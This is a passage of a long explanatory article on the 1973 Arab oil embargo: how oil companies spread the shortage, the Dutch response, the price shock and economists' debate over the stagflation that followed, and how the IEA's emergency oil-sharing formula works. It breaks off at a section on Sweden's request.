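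An embargo on Rotterdam therefore threatened Belgium and West Germany as well as the Netherlands. The Dutch government had bargaining power because it could keep oil meant for its neighbours. The country also got 45 percent of its energy from its own natural gas, and sold gas to West Germany, Belgium and France.

#### Emergency measures

Tankers took about six weeks to sail from the Gulf to Rotterdam around Africa, so the Dutch government could not know how bad the shortage was until late November. It acted earlier, partly because the oil companies urged it to. On 31 October it activated a 1939 rationing law, and from 4 November it banned private driving on a series of Sundays. It also asked motorists to keep below 100 kilometres an hour, and about 90 percent did. Officials estimated that the Sunday ban cut petrol use by about 10 percent and the lower speeds by another 5 percent.

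Forecasts then became much worse. On 30 November the economics minister, Ruud Lubbers, told the cabinet to expect 60 percent less oil in December than a year earlier, and 50 percent less in January. The cabinet decided to ration petrol, and parliament gave it emergency powers over wages and prices.

By early January Lubbers himself doubted that rationing was necessary. The prime minister, Joop den Uyl, and most of the cabinet went ahead, mainly because they feared that changing policy would make them look weak. Rationing began on 12 January and soon broke down. Drivers filled their tanks across the border, and Dutch filling stations that were losing business sold petrol without coupons. The motor industry's association calculated that the coupons would have allowed 4,866 million litres of petrol over a full year, not counting extra allocations for the police and others. That was slightly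 more than the 4,865 million litres it estimated the country would have used in 1973 without an oil crisis. The cabinet ended the scheme on 4 February.

#### The actual loss of oil

On 5 December a senior energy official, A.T.T. van Rhijn, told ministers that Dutch supplies were down 20 to 25 percent and that the embargo was not working. In January Lubbers put arrivals at about 70 percent of normal. Den Uyl disagreed, saying December's supply had been half that of a year earlier, although the government had publicly cited a 30 percent drop to avoid alarm. By late January officials expected a shortfall of 22 percent for January and February.

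The government got most of these figures from the oil companies, and several ministers distrusted them. The transport minister later said that his man in the pilot service at the harbour entrance had counted more oil coming in than the official figures showed. But such a count could not separate oil for the Netherlands from oil bound for Germany or Belgium.

Lubbers also reported that stocks were almost intact at the end of December, but the loss of supply could still have been large, because Dutch consumption had fallen by about a third and exports had fallen even further. On 30 November the cabinet decided to cut home consumption of oil products by 20 percent and aimed to cut exports by 40 percent. Exports fell by more than half in the first half of December. According to a passage that the cabinet left out of a published policy paper, the export cut was larger than the fall in domestic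 sales strictly justified. The Dutch therefore passed on to their neighbours part of the shortage that the companies had allocated to them.

The Oil & Gas Journal estimates that the Netherlands still had almost twice as much oil as it needed for its own consumption, which explains why the public saw so little of the shortage that ministers had predicted. Dutch industry was still vulnerable, because the port and the refineries made their money from the oil that passed through them.

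#### The European Community's response

The Dutch wanted the Community to share oil in proportion to need and keep trade between its members open. When the Community's foreign ministers met on 5 and 6 November, Michel Jobert of France replied that the Dutch had brought the embargo on themselves and could not appeal to the Common Market. The British foreign secretary, Alec Douglas-Home, explained that Britain was still receiving a good deal of Arab oil and did not want to give the producers an excuse to stop it. He also thought nobody could keep a sharing plan secret in Brussels. Belgium and West Germany were more sympathetic, largely because they needed Rotterdam, but offered only verbal support.

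On 20 November the nine governments agreed to protest jointly in the Arab capitals, but the protest achieved very little. To get French support for it, the Dutch had to promise to abstain on a United Nations resolution they had originally supported, which opposed French nuclear tests.

By then the companies were giving the Netherlands much of what it had asked its partners for. On 5 December Dutch ministers concluded that formal sharing could leave them worse off, because other governments would take Dutch gas into account when dividing supplies. They continued to call publicly for solidarity and expressed disappointment when the Copenhagen summit of 14 and 15 December failed to agree on sharing, but they were privately satisfied.

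#### The threat to gas exports

Lubbers told parliament in mid-November that if the Community would not act together on energy, the Netherlands would defend its own interests, which could involve natural gas. A few days later the foreign minister, Max van der Stoel, reminded his West German counterpart how much West Germany depended on Dutch gas. He warned that if Britain and France refused to share, the Dutch public would demand restrictions on exports. But in cabinet he argued against open threats, because cutting exports would mostly hurt West Germany and Belgium, which were supporting the Dutch.

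At Copenhagen, West Germany helped to defeat French proposals that the Dutch opposed. Van der Stoel believed that West German and Belgian support owed a good deal to the two countries' dependence on the Netherlands for energy. Hellema and colleagues say only that Rotterdam's oil and Dutch gas may have influenced West Germany's position. West Germany also had other reasons, including its wish to stay close to Washington. The Dutch never carried out their threat to restrict gas exports, and although the pressure may have won them diplomatic support, it was the oil companies that supplied their oil.

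### Losses by country

Nobody measured the losses of all five main countries in the same way. The figures below show roughly how they fared.

| Country | Arab classification | Loss of oil |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Embargoed | 20–25% of supplies (Dutch official's estimate, early December) |
| United States | Embargoed | 7.4% of total supply (February 1974) |
| Britain | Friendly | Smaller than the Dutch loss, according to the same official |
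| France | Friendly | Smaller than the Dutch loss, according to the same official |
| Japan | Neutral, then friendly | 9% of consumption (CIA forecast, November) |

The Dutch figure is far worse than the American one, but it probably includes oil that the Dutch would have exported, and it comes from the middle of the crisis. Shell told the Dutch parliament in 1975 that the country's shortage had been no greater than the average for all countries. Sampson, citing later US Senate testimony by the Harvard professor Robert Stobaugh, writes that the United States lost a somewhat larger share of its oil than other countries did. If so, the Dutch loss on a comparable measure must have been well below 20 percent.

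American imports of Arab oil fell from 1.2 million barrels a day before the embargo to 18,000 in February 1974. The companies replaced little of the lost oil with Iranian oil, because Exxon and the others did not dare to favour their own country. Imports from Iran rose only from 200,000 to 400,000 barrels a day, a small part of Iran's output.

American policy added to the country's loss of oil. The economist Alan Greenspan told Time (*Facing the Shortage Alone*) there was considerable evidence that large amounts of oil were being diverted from the United States to countries where it sold for more. From 1 February 1974 a federal programme also required refiners with more than their share of crude to sell the surplus to competitors at controlled prices. Many smaller refiners then stopped bidding for foreign oil, which cost up to $20 a barrel, because they expected to get cheaper oil from their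 rivals.

Britain and France did better than the Netherlands, so their friendly status, or their pressure on the companies, may have helped. But they did not get the full protection that the Arab rules promised. By mid-November, British newspapers were complaining that the companies were cutting everyone's supplies by the same percentage. Japan, which had no big oil company of its own, bought replacement cargoes outside its long-term contracts at almost any price, according to CSIS. The Virginia Quarterly Review reports that Japan and Western Europe worried during the embargo about whether the companies were sharing oil fairly, but that most importing governments were later satisfied.

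### When a destination embargo fails

The rerouting depended first on oil being fungible, although Van Rhijn warned ministers that refineries' need for particular crudes made switching harder.

Rerouting also required enough oil from outside the embargo. Iran, Nigeria and Venezuela could help to supply two embargoed countries because Arab producers were still supplying most other importers. They could not have done so if the Arab states had embargoed all of Western Europe, which got about 70 percent of its oil from Arab producers in 1972. Each company also needed non-Arab sources. Shell and BP had plenty, but in early December Chevron, a part-owner of Aramco, was failing to get any crude into the Netherlands.

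The exchange was quick because tankers, unlike pipelines, can change destination at sea. In October the Dutch had considered pumping oil backwards through the pipeline from Antwerp to Rotterdam, but diverting ships was far simpler. The producers could check a cargo's papers at loading but had little means of tracking the ship afterwards, and several did not try.

Lastly, the companies that moved the oil did not belong to the producers, but they carefully obeyed the ban on shipping Arab oil to the embargoed countries because they could lose their concessions. Stobaugh testified that Saudi Arabia found the embargo easier to enforce because it had only four companies to deal with. A hundred buyers using independent tankers would have been much harder to police. Chandler argued that small companies and state-owned ones would have led the importing countries to fight over the oil. Both may be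 right, because more traders would have made the ban easier to evade but might have sent the oil to whoever paid most.

The companies could also share the losses without a serious quarrel because the losses stayed fairly small. Sampson writes that if the production cuts had kept growing, the companies would have had to choose between leaving Europe seriously short and sending it Venezuelan oil that the United States needed. The Arab producers began to relax the cuts at the end of December, before the companies had to make that choice.

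## The price shock and its economic damage

The oil companies could spread the shortage among importers, but they could not protect any of them from the rise in price. The posted price of Saudi Arabia's main export crude rose from about $3 a barrel in early October 1973 to $11.65 on 1 January 1974. Yet the net loss of oil was only about 4 million barrels a day, or 7 percent of consumption.

### From $3 to $11.65 a barrel

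| Date | Posted price per barrel | Change from previous price |
|---|---|---|
| June 1971 | $2.29 | |
| February 1973 | $2.90 | +27% |
| Early October 1973 | about $3.01 | +4% |
| 16 October 1973 | $5.12 | +70% |
| 1 January 1974 | $11.65 | +128% |

*Do We Really Know that Oil Caused the Great Stagflation?* (Barsky and Kilian, 2002) argues that growing demand caused the October increase. After the Tehran agreement of 1971 fixed a schedule of prices in dollars, the dollar lost value, American inflation rose, and demand for oil grew much faster than either side had expected. By September 1973 every OPEC country was ready to ask for new terms. They had raised their combined output from 29.9 million barrels a day in January to 32.7 million in September, so they had not created the shortage.

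The dates support this argument, because the $5.12 price came a day before the production cuts. The war may have made the Gulf governments bolder, but the cuts can help explain only the second increase, from $5.12 to $11.65.

### How a 7 percent loss can multiply the price

Rearranging the definition of elasticity gives a rough estimate of how far a shortage will raise the price:

% change in price ≈ % change in quantity ÷ elasticity

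A 7 percent loss of supply raises the price by 70 percent if the short-run elasticity of demand is −0.1, and by 140 percent if it is −0.05. The posted price actually rose by 287 percent between early October and January.

The approximation works well for small changes and badly for large ones. It measures every step of the increase against the original price. If the elasticity stays constant, each further loss of supply adds a percentage to a price that has already risen, so the increases compound. The exact formula is then:

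new price ÷ old price = (new quantity ÷ old quantity)^(1 ÷ elasticity)

| Short-run elasticity | Price rise, approximation | Price rise, exact formula | Resulting price, starting from $3.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 70% | 107% | $6.22 |
| −0.05 | 140% | 327% | $12.85 |

Small differences in elasticity therefore imply large differences in the price increase. The production cuts would account for the whole increase from $3.01 to $11.65 if the elasticity were about −0.05, but only for the part above $5.12 if it were about −0.09.

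Even the exact formula assumes that the elasticity is the same at $3 as at $12, which is unlikely, because more users can justify switching fuels at the higher price. It also assumes that demand does not shift, although frightened buyers were trying to stockpile oil. The producing governments also set the posted price themselves, and they more than doubled it in January, just as the Arab producers were relaxing their cuts. Oil stayed expensive after the embargo ended. The calculation shows that a 7 percent loss could have produced such a price, but the producers also had to decide to charge it and keep it there.

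### Auctions and hoarding

The producers learned from a few public sales how much they could charge. Most crude was sold under long-term contracts, at prices tied to the posted price. In December 1973 Iran's national oil company auctioned some of its oil and received bids of about $17 a barrel, more than three times the posted price. In Nigeria one bid exceeded $22. When the Gulf ministers met in Tehran later that month, they could present a price of $11.65 as moderate.

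The auction prices probably overstated what buyers would have paid for all their oil. A refiner with nine barrels under contract at $4 could buy a tenth at $17 and pay an average of only $5.30. Companies without contracts had no cheaper oil to bring down their average, but many of them feared having to close their refineries.

Importers also pushed up the price by buying oil they did not yet need. According to Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, nervous industrial countries built up their inventories aggressively, which did much to sustain the price increase. The loss of 4 million barrels a day was 7 percent of consumption, so total consumption was about 57 million barrels a day. Adding ten days' consumption to stocks over a hundred days would have required an extra 5.7 million barrels a day, more than the producers had taken off the market. The Netherlands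 still had almost all of its oil stocks at the end of December, which shows how little of its reserves a frightened country might use.

Motorists did the same on a smaller scale. AIER, an American free-market research group, describes drivers waiting for hours to fill tanks that were already half full. If 100 million drivers each keep an extra five gallons in the tank, they take about 12 million barrels out of the supply system. This extra demand occurs only once, but in a panic it can come within days and empty the filling stations. Each driver has good reason to top up when others do, even though everyone would be better off if nobody did.

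### How the producers earned more by selling less

Producers gain from a joint cut in output when the price rises more than enough to make up for the lost sales. A country that cuts its output by 25 percent needs a price increase of one-third to earn the same amount as before, and the October increase was already 70 percent.

In mid-1973 Gulf governments received $1.70 a barrel, or about 59 percent of the posted price. If that share stayed the same, a participating country that had been producing 100 barrels would have earned roughly the following.

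| Period | Barrels produced | Government revenue per barrel | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1973 | 100 | $1.70 | $170 |
| November 1973 | 75 | $3.00 | $225 |
| January 1974 | 85 | $6.83 | $581 |

The producers' revenue rose by about a third in November, when the cuts were deepest, and had more than tripled by January. They could also still sell the oil they had left in the ground. Unlike the 1967 embargo, the cuts made money for the producers, so importers could not count on them running short of cash.

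The producers that gained most were those that charged the higher price without cutting production, as Iran did. On the same assumptions, a country that kept producing all 100 barrels would have earned $683 in January. Each producer therefore did best if the others made the cuts. The producers' gains also depended on inelastic demand, which did not last indefinitely, as the price falls of the 1980s showed.

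### Price controls and queues in the United States

Federal controls kept American fuel below the price at which supply would have matched demand, so drivers wanted more petrol than filling stations had. A government allocation system and queues, rather than price, determined who got it.

Before the embargo the government had introduced a voluntary programme to share out scarce fuel. In November Congress passed the Emergency Petroleum Allocation Act, which wrote the price controls into law and made allocation compulsory. CSIS explains that the programme divided supplies according to customers' purchases in an earlier base period. This was simple to administer, but it did not adjust when demand changed. If people drove less to holiday resorts and more to local shops, the resorts still received their old share while city filling stations ran dry. Suppliers could not correct the mismatch by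 selling to whoever would pay more. Some states also allowed motorists to buy petrol only on odd or even dates.

The economists Frech and Lee estimated in 1987 that time spent in queues added 12 percent to the cost of petrol for city drivers in December 1973 and 50 percent in March 1974. For rural drivers, the figures were 24 and 84 percent. If petrol cost 50 cents a gallon, a city driver in March was in effect paying 75 cents, but the filling station received only 50, so the extra 25 cents gave nobody a reason to produce or import more fuel. AIER argues that higher prices would have stopped the panic buying. They would at least have made it more expensive to top up a half-full tank.

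The controls discouraged domestic production in the same way. Resources points out that American producers had less reason to expand because they could not charge the much higher price of imported oil. It considers the resulting shortfall a significant cause of the queues. From August 1973, however, producers could sell output above a field's 1972 level at the market price, so the incentive was weakest for keeping up production from existing wells. New wells would have taken too long to end the queues that winter anyway.

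Congress had reason to control prices, because American producers would otherwise have received the world price for oil that cost them no more to pump than before, and poorer households would have had less to spend on everything else. The controls limited this transfer from consumers to producers, but they made the physical shortage worse.

### The recession and the inflation

The American economy shrank from late 1973 to early 1975 while inflation rose, a combination economists call stagflation. Barsky and Kilian give the following annual rates.

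| Period | Growth in real output | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1970 to late 1973 | +4.3% | 5.2% |
| Late 1973 to early 1975 | −1.8% | 9.6% |
| Early 1975 to early 1980 | +3.8% | 7.0% |

These inflation figures cover goods and services produced in the United States. Consumer prices, which include imported oil directly, were rising at a double-digit rate by early 1974. Unemployment reached 9 percent in May 1975. General price controls also distort the record, because they held down measured inflation in 1973 and their removal in April 1974 added to it.

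CSIS estimates that the oil price shock cost the United States about 2.5 percent of its economy. The country imported about 6.2 million barrels a day, so an increase of $8 a barrel would have added about $18 billion a year to its import bill, a little over 1 percent of an economy of about $1.5 trillion. Because the extra import bill was much smaller than the estimated total cost, economists have looked for something that could have multiplied the damage, or for a different cause.

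#### Hamilton on oil supply losses

James Hamilton began his case by noting in *Historical Causes of Postwar Oil Shocks and Recessions* (1985) that all but one of the American recessions since the Second World War had followed a sharp increase in the price of oil, typically by about nine months. He updated the list in *Oil shocks and economic recessions* (2011) and still found only one exception. He also found that a recession had followed every disruption of the oil market but one.

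An oil price rise that comes before a recession did not necessarily cause it, because a boom can push up the price of oil shortly before the economy turns down. Hamilton addressed this problem in 1983 by studying how the American oil industry worked before 1973. Regulators in Texas and other states matched production to demand, so a boom changed the quantity of oil more than its price. Large price changes usually had some other cause, such as a strike or the closing of the Suez Canal. Hamilton also found that past oil prices improved forecasts of economic output.

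Hamilton regards the 1973 production cuts as another shock from outside the economy. Arab production in November was 4.4 million barrels a day lower than in September, a loss equal to 7.5 percent of world output. Other countries replaced only a small part of it. Kilian later objected that Saudi and Kuwaiti production had been unusually high in September and would have fallen somewhat in any case.

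The recession also fits Hamilton's pattern imperfectly. It began in November 1973, only weeks after the first big price increase, so oil is unlikely to have started it. The steepest fall in output came in the winter of 1974–75, which roughly matches his usual delay. The statistical link, too, became unstable as new data arrived. Hamilton responded by counting an oil price increase only if it took the price above its highest level of the previous year. This measure predicts recessions better, but he devised it after seeing which price increases had preceded them.

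#### Barsky and Kilian on money and demand

Barsky and Kilian reverse the usual order of cause and effect. The Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates broke down in the early 1970s, and central banks in the United States and other industrial countries let the money supply grow very quickly. They argue that this caused a boom, which raised the prices of oil and other commodities and was followed by inflation and a slump.

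They built a small mathematical model to see whether money alone could produce stagflation. Some firms in the model are "sleepy" and raise their prices only as fast as prices rose in the previous quarter. The others respond to current demand. The sleepy share is e^(−0.08t), where t is the number of quarters since the change in policy, so 53 percent of firms are still sleepy after two years. When money growth increases, output rises at first because most prices lag. As more firms adjust, output begins to fall while inflation keeps climbing.

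Barsky and Kilian raised annual money growth in the model by 4 percentage points from the start of 1971. They left oil out and let the central bank tighten policy slightly as inflation rose.

| Annual rate | Model | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth, early 1971 to autumn 1973 | +4.8% | +5.2% |
| Output growth, late 1973 to early 1975 | −3.0% | −1.8% |
| Inflation, early 1971 to autumn 1973 | 5.1% | 4.9% |
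| Inflation, late 1973 to early 1975 | 10.4% | 9.6% |

The match is close, but the figure of 0.08 was chosen to fit the timing of the actual boom and slump. The exercise shows that money could have caused something like the events of 1973 to 1975 without an oil shock, but it is weak evidence that money did.

The evidence from other markets is more persuasive. Scrap metal nearly doubled in price between October 1972 and October 1973, and by early 1974 it cost almost four times what it had in October 1972. Timber and wood pulp also rose steeply, and none of these goods was under embargo. The Federal Reserve had begun to tighten monetary policy early in 1973. Two-thirds of the fall in consumer confidence in 1973 and 1974 came before the oil crisis.

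If demand drove up the price of oil, producers would normally have sold more, but output fell. Barsky and Kilian reply that long-term contracts had kept the price below the market level, which encouraged buyers to use more oil than they otherwise would have. When producers abandoned the contracts, the price jumped and sales fell, much as they would after a government removed a price ceiling.

In a comment published with Barsky and Kilian's paper, the economist Olivier Blanchard agreed that the economy had overheated and would have slowed even without an oil shock. But he did not think money could explain why inflation kept rising while unemployment was high. He pointed out that low-cost OPEC countries cut their output while high-cost producers elsewhere raised theirs, which suggests a cartel rather than a surge in demand. The oil price also stayed high during the recession, when demand was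 weak.

Blanchard also described how a modest rise in energy costs could cause much more inflation. Suppose energy accounts for 5 percent of household spending and its price rises by 50 percent relative to other goods. This adds 2.5 percent to the cost of living directly. Workers then demand higher wages to compensate, and firms raise prices to cover them. If half of the increase feeds into wages immediately and the central bank allows it, inflation rises by about 5 percentage points.

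Alan Blinder, the other published commentator, thought Barsky and Kilian had neglected government spending, which Nixon increased before the 1972 election and then cut sharply. He saw no need to choose either oil or the economy as the sole cause, because each could affect the other. Hamilton replied that if economic conditions had caused the Arab production cuts, non-Arab exporters facing the same conditions should have cut production too, but they did not. Barsky and Kilian's account therefore explains the October price increase well, but not the Arab production cuts.

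#### Bernanke and colleagues on the central bank's response

A central bank that fears inflation after an oil shock may raise interest rates, which reduces borrowing and spending. Bernanke, Gertler and Watson (1997), in *Systematic Monetary Policy and the Effects of Oil Price Shocks*, tried to separate the damage done by this response from that done by the shock itself.

They used a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts several variables from recent values of all of them. It covered output, prices, commodity prices, oil prices and three interest rates, with monthly data from 1965 to 1995. They simulated an oil price shock twice, first letting the Federal Reserve respond as it usually had, then holding its interest rate steady. The difference between the two results was the effect of the Federal Reserve's response, which accounted for two-thirds to three-quarters of the lost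 output.

For 1974 and 1975, however, Bernanke and colleagues found that oil explained little of the fall in output, even when they included the Federal Reserve's usual response to an oil shock. The main cause was the rise in other commodity prices, which had led the Federal Reserve to raise rates sharply. When they held the interest rate steady throughout, their simulation showed no recession. They did not conclude that the Federal Reserve had made a mistake, because lower rates would also have meant higher inflation.

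Hamilton and Herrera (2000), in *Oil Shocks and Aggregate Macroeconomic Behavior*, doubted that such a policy was possible. It would have required an interest rate 9 percentage points below its actual 1974 level. In a similar simulation of a typical oil shock, the Federal Reserve would have had to set rates lower than the public expected for 36 months in a row. People would have noticed long before then and begun to expect more inflation, which tends to push interest rates up.

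They also objected that the equations related each month's figures only to those of the previous seven months. Earlier studies had found that oil shocks did most of their damage after three or four quarters, so a seven-month limit would miss much of it. When Hamilton and Herrera extended the limit to twelve months using the same data, the effect of an oil shock on output typically doubled. With the longer period, holding interest rates steady did little to prevent the downturn and nearly doubled the effect on prices. The objection is serious because statistical tests also favoured the longer period.

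#### Later estimates

According to *Oil prices, monetary policy, and the macroeconomy*, two studies by Bernanke and colleagues, the second from 2004, attribute at most half of the observed falls in output to oil and most of the falls to higher interest rates.

Kilian, in *Oil Price Shocks, Monetary Policy and Stagflation*, re-examined the evidence using data up to 2008 and equations that included values from the previous twelve months. He found that oil price shocks had little cumulative effect on American output or inflation in the mid-1970s. He noted that the Federal Reserve lowered interest rates after the October 1973 price increase and raised them only after the second increase, in January 1974. That timing is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Fed immediately tightened policy to fight oil-driven inflation.

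In *Does the Fed Respond to Oil Price Shocks?*, Kilian and Lewis found that before 1987 the Federal Reserve reacted to oil price increases themselves rather than to the inflation they caused. They found no systematic response after 1987. These results weaken Bernanke and colleagues' explanation for earlier recessions, although Kilian is defending a theory he helped create.

Estimates of oil's contribution to the 1974–75 slump range from very little to about 2.5 percent of output. Economists more widely agree that inflation was already rising and that the economy was due to slow. Oil prices also rose steeply between 2003 and mid-2008, but stagflation did not return. Kilian credits central banks' firmer commitment to stable prices, while other economists point to more flexible wages. On either view, the same loss of supply would probably have done less harm to an economy that had inflation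 under control.

### Oil-importing developing countries

Poorer importers had fewer ways to absorb the higher price. A country that imported 50,000 barrels a day would have paid about $55 million a year at $3 a barrel and $200 million at $11. To find the dollars it needed, it had to export more, borrow or cut other imports. The recession in rich countries made exporting harder. The International Monetary Fund set up a lending facility in 1974 to help countries pay for oil, but the loans added to their debts.

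The Arab producers promised to supply African and Muslim countries in full, but those countries still had to pay the higher price. South Vietnam also lost its deliveries, because the companies supplying it stopped shipments when the embargo on the United States began. American military reserves in the Pacific kept it supplied until Saudi Arabia agreed to sell it oil in early 1974. By then inflation had badly damaged its economy, and the damage continued after the embargo ended.

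## The International Energy Agency's oil-sharing agreement

Western governments already had a plan for sharing oil in 1973, but they never used it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which represents industrial countries, could divide supplies among its European members in an emergency if all of its members agreed. No government formally proposed doing so, according to the International Energy Agency's official history, published in 1994. Ulf Lantzke, who ran the Agency in its early years, thought governments had too little information to act, trusted the market to adjust, and may have feared offending the exporters.

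### The Washington conference and France's refusal

On 12 December 1973 Kissinger proposed that Europe, North America and Japan form an "Energy Action Group". Ministers from thirteen industrial countries met in Washington from 11 to 13 February 1974, while the embargo on the United States was still in force. The United States proposed a formula for sharing oil in emergencies and offered to share part of its own supply. Kissinger warned that the alternative was "a vicious cycle of competition, autarky, rivalry, and depression", according to an *Editorial Note* by the State Department's Office of the Historian.

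Twelve of the thirteen countries accepted the whole closing statement. The Bulletin of the European Communities' *Final Communiqué of the Washington Conference* (1974) records that France rejected the paragraphs that set out a joint programme, including emergency sharing, and that created a group of officials to develop it.

In *Press conference given by Michel Jobert* (1974), the French foreign minister complained that nobody had explained how the programme would differ from the OECD's existing work. He objected to a "club" of rich importers and wanted a large international conference first, with smaller groups then carrying out its decisions. When a reporter suggested that he was posing for the Arabs, he answered that France was defending its national interests.

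Those interests included freedom to bargain alone. Before the conference, France had insisted that the European Community remain free to make its own deals with oil producers, according to *NIXONS OIL TALKS France adopts tough attitude* (1974), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. Kissinger opposed such deals, saying the world economy would collapse if every country tried to gain at its neighbours' expense.

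The American and French governments both said they wanted to talk to the producers, so they mainly disagreed about whether importers should organise themselves first. The United States argued for a common front because importers that negotiate separately can end up bidding against each other. But France risked losing its friendly status with the Arab producers if it joined a group led by an embargoed country. Jobert had also found Arab governments suspicious of the conference when he toured the region.

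Later events partly supported each side. Time reported in 1974 that the importers' group had to shelve its planned conference with the producers because Arab governments did not want a confrontation over prices. France was still pursuing its own producer–consumer conference that November, according to NZPA-Reuter's *New oil agency created*.

The other twelve countries continued in Brussels as the Energy Co-ordinating Group, and Austria, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and Turkey joined them. By November they had drafted a treaty and a plan for an agency to run it. They placed the agency inside the OECD, partly because a completely new organisation might have looked like a challenge to the producers. The OECD could create the agency only if no member voted against it, so France had a veto, but it abstained on 15 November, along with Finland and Greece. Three days later sixteen countries signed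 the Agreement on an International Energy Program. Norway, a new oil producer, negotiated a separate arrangement.

### Emergency stocks

Each member must hold enough oil to maintain its consumption for a set number of days without net imports. The *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (2018), the treaty in its current form, keeps the original starting level of 60 days and provides for a rise to 90. Members raised the requirement to 70 days in mid-1976 and to 90 on 1 January 1980.

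Ninety days of net imports can be much less than ninety days of consumption. A country that imports 40 percent of its oil needs stocks equal to only 36 days' use. Members cannot count oil in pipelines, in tankers at sea, at filling stations or in military stores. They also subtract 10 percent from the rest to allow for unusable oil.

Governments may own the stocks, require companies to hold them or set up an agency to hold them, according to the IEA's *Oil security and emergency response*. The treaty would also let members count spare oil production and the ability to switch to other fuels, but by 1994 they had not agreed how much credit to give for either.

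### The 7 and 12 percent triggers

Members must also have plans ready to reduce consumption. How much they must cut depends on how much oil the whole group has lost, or can expect to lose, compared with its consumption over a recent four-quarter base period.

| Group's loss of supply | Required cut in each member's consumption | Sharing among members |
|---|---|---|
| Under 7% | None | None, unless one member is hit separately |
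| 7% to under 12% | 7% | Yes |
| 12% or more | 10% | Yes |

Emergency stocks cover whatever the savings do not. If the group loses 7 percent, members save the whole amount and draw no stocks. If it loses 30 percent, they save 10 percent and draw the other 20 percent from stocks. When the required withdrawals add up to half of the compulsory stocks, members must decide on further measures, which may include deeper cuts in consumption. A member with more than its compulsory stocks can use the surplus instead of reducing consumption.

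### How the formula divides the oil

The treaty gives each member a supply right, which is the amount of oil it may keep or receive from current production and imports:

supply right = permitted consumption − stock drawdown

Permitted consumption is normal consumption minus the required saving. To find the drawdown, the Agency first calculates the group's remaining shortfall, which is the total permitted consumption minus the oil actually available. It then divides this shortfall among the members in proportion to their compulsory stocks:

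member's drawdown = group shortfall × (member's compulsory stocks ÷ group's compulsory stocks)

Since the compulsory stocks depend on net imports, the heaviest importers draw the most from storage.

Suppose a group has three members, A, B and C, which together consume 200 units a day. An embargo aimed mainly at B removes 20 units, or 10 percent, so every member must save 7 percent.

| Units per day | A | B | C | Group |
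|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal consumption | 100 | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| Normal net imports | 40 | 50 | 10 | 100 |
| Oil available in the emergency | 95 | 35 | 50 | 180 |
| Permitted consumption | 93 | 46.5 | 46.5 | 186 |
| Stock drawdown | 2.4 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Supply right | 90.6 | 43.5 | 45.9 | 180 |
| Oil to give up (−) or receive (+) | −4.4 | +8.5 | −4.1 | 0 |

B has lost 30 percent of its oil, but with sharing, it has to cut consumption by only 7 percent, the same as A and C. C gives up oil even though the embargo has not reduced its supply.

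The formula also penalises a member that has neglected its stocks. If B had none, its supply right would still be 43.5 units, because the formula counts the other 3 as coming from storage. B would then have to cut consumption by 13 percent.

The group's compulsory stocks are 9,000 units, or 90 days of its normal imports. At 6 units a day, members would take 750 days to use half of them. But if the group lost 30 percent of its oil, it would draw 40 units a day and use half in about 112 days.

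### How the companies would move the oil

The Agency planned to rely on oil companies, which had already spread the shortage among importing countries in 1973. Under its emergency manual, companies would first rearrange their own deliveries, knowing which members were short. If that was not enough, the Agency would ask for offers and match suppliers with buyers. Governments would order companies to deliver oil only as a last resort. The main change from 1973 was that companies would follow a formula governments had agreed on instead of deciding for themselves who went short.

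Members would still pay for shared oil, at prices based on comparable commercial sales. The Agency at first wanted companies to use long-term contract prices rather than the more volatile spot prices, which buyers pay for single cargoes. It dropped this guidance in 1983, partly because companies seemed unlikely to volunteer oil for less than other customers would pay. Sharing could therefore protect a member from an unusually large physical shortage, but not from a rise in the world price.

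### A member that alone loses supply

A selective embargo can seriously harm one country without cutting the group's oil supply by 7 percent. The treaty therefore has a separate trigger for a member whose own consumption would fall by more than 7 percent. That member bears the first 7 percent, and the others make up the rest in proportion to their consumption, either by saving oil or by drawing on stocks.

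In the example, suppose B loses 10 units and the others lose nothing. The group has lost only 5 percent, so the general trigger does not apply. B absorbs 3.5 units, which is 7 percent of its consumption, and is entitled to the other 6.5. A supplies 4.3 units and C supplies 2.2, each a little over 4 percent of its own consumption.

Under this rule, the Netherlands' partners would have owed it oil in 1973 if its consumption had fallen far enough. An exporter therefore could not hurt one member without reducing the oil available to all of them.

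### How sharing begins

To avoid another failure caused by the need for unanimity, the treaty makes the Agency's staff responsible for determining whether a loss of oil supply has reached a level that triggers sharing. If they find that it has, sharing goes ahead unless members vote to stop it.

Government representatives review the finding in several stages, each lasting up to 48 hours, and members then have 15 days to act. The IEA puts the longest possible delay at 24 days in the second volume of its history. Members can shorten the process if they all agree. The redirected oil would then take some weeks to arrive.

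Each member has three general votes, plus votes based on its share of the group's oil consumption. In the 2018 text, the United States has 45 of the 187 combined votes and Luxembourg has three. To stop sharing after a group-wide loss, members need 60 percent of the combined votes and the support of 22 of the 29 countries. Stopping help for a single member requires 26 countries, whatever their size, so any four can keep that help going. This higher threshold protects a targeted country from allies that don't want to provoke the exporter.

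The treaty contains no formal penalties for a member that refuses to share oil. The Agency could deny that member some benefits, but otherwise relied on members' interest in preserving the system.

### The 1979 oil crisis

A revolution in Iran cut the country's oil exports to almost nothing in December 1978. By March 1979 the Agency expected a shortage of about 2 million barrels a day, or 5 percent of its members' consumption. That was too small for the general trigger, but large enough to raise prices steeply, because demand for oil is very inelastic in the short run.

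Members agreed to reduce their demand by 5 percent. The promise was not legally binding, and it applied to the group as a whole, so no government had a fixed amount to save. The Agency later criticised the decision for both reasons. By the end of the year oil cost between $25 and $30 a barrel, about twice as much as in January.

Buyers made the shortage worse by competing for oil to store. The Agency's figures, which measure stocks against the previous year's net imports, show that stocks did not fall during the first months of the crisis and rose substantially afterwards.

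| 1 July | Stocks, in days of net imports |
|---|---|
| 1978 | 112 |
| 1979 | 113 |
| 1980 | 138 |
| 1981 | 159 |

If imports were about the same in 1978 and 1979, the 25 days added by July 1980 equalled roughly 7 percent of a year's imports. Some of this was probably oil that companies could not sell, since consumption was falling by 1980. Even so, members as a group had not drawn down their stocks when Iranian oil was lost. The treaty may have encouraged some buying, because the stock level it required was still rising towards 90 days. A few governments saw the problem and stopped buying for their strategic stocks.

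#### Sweden's request

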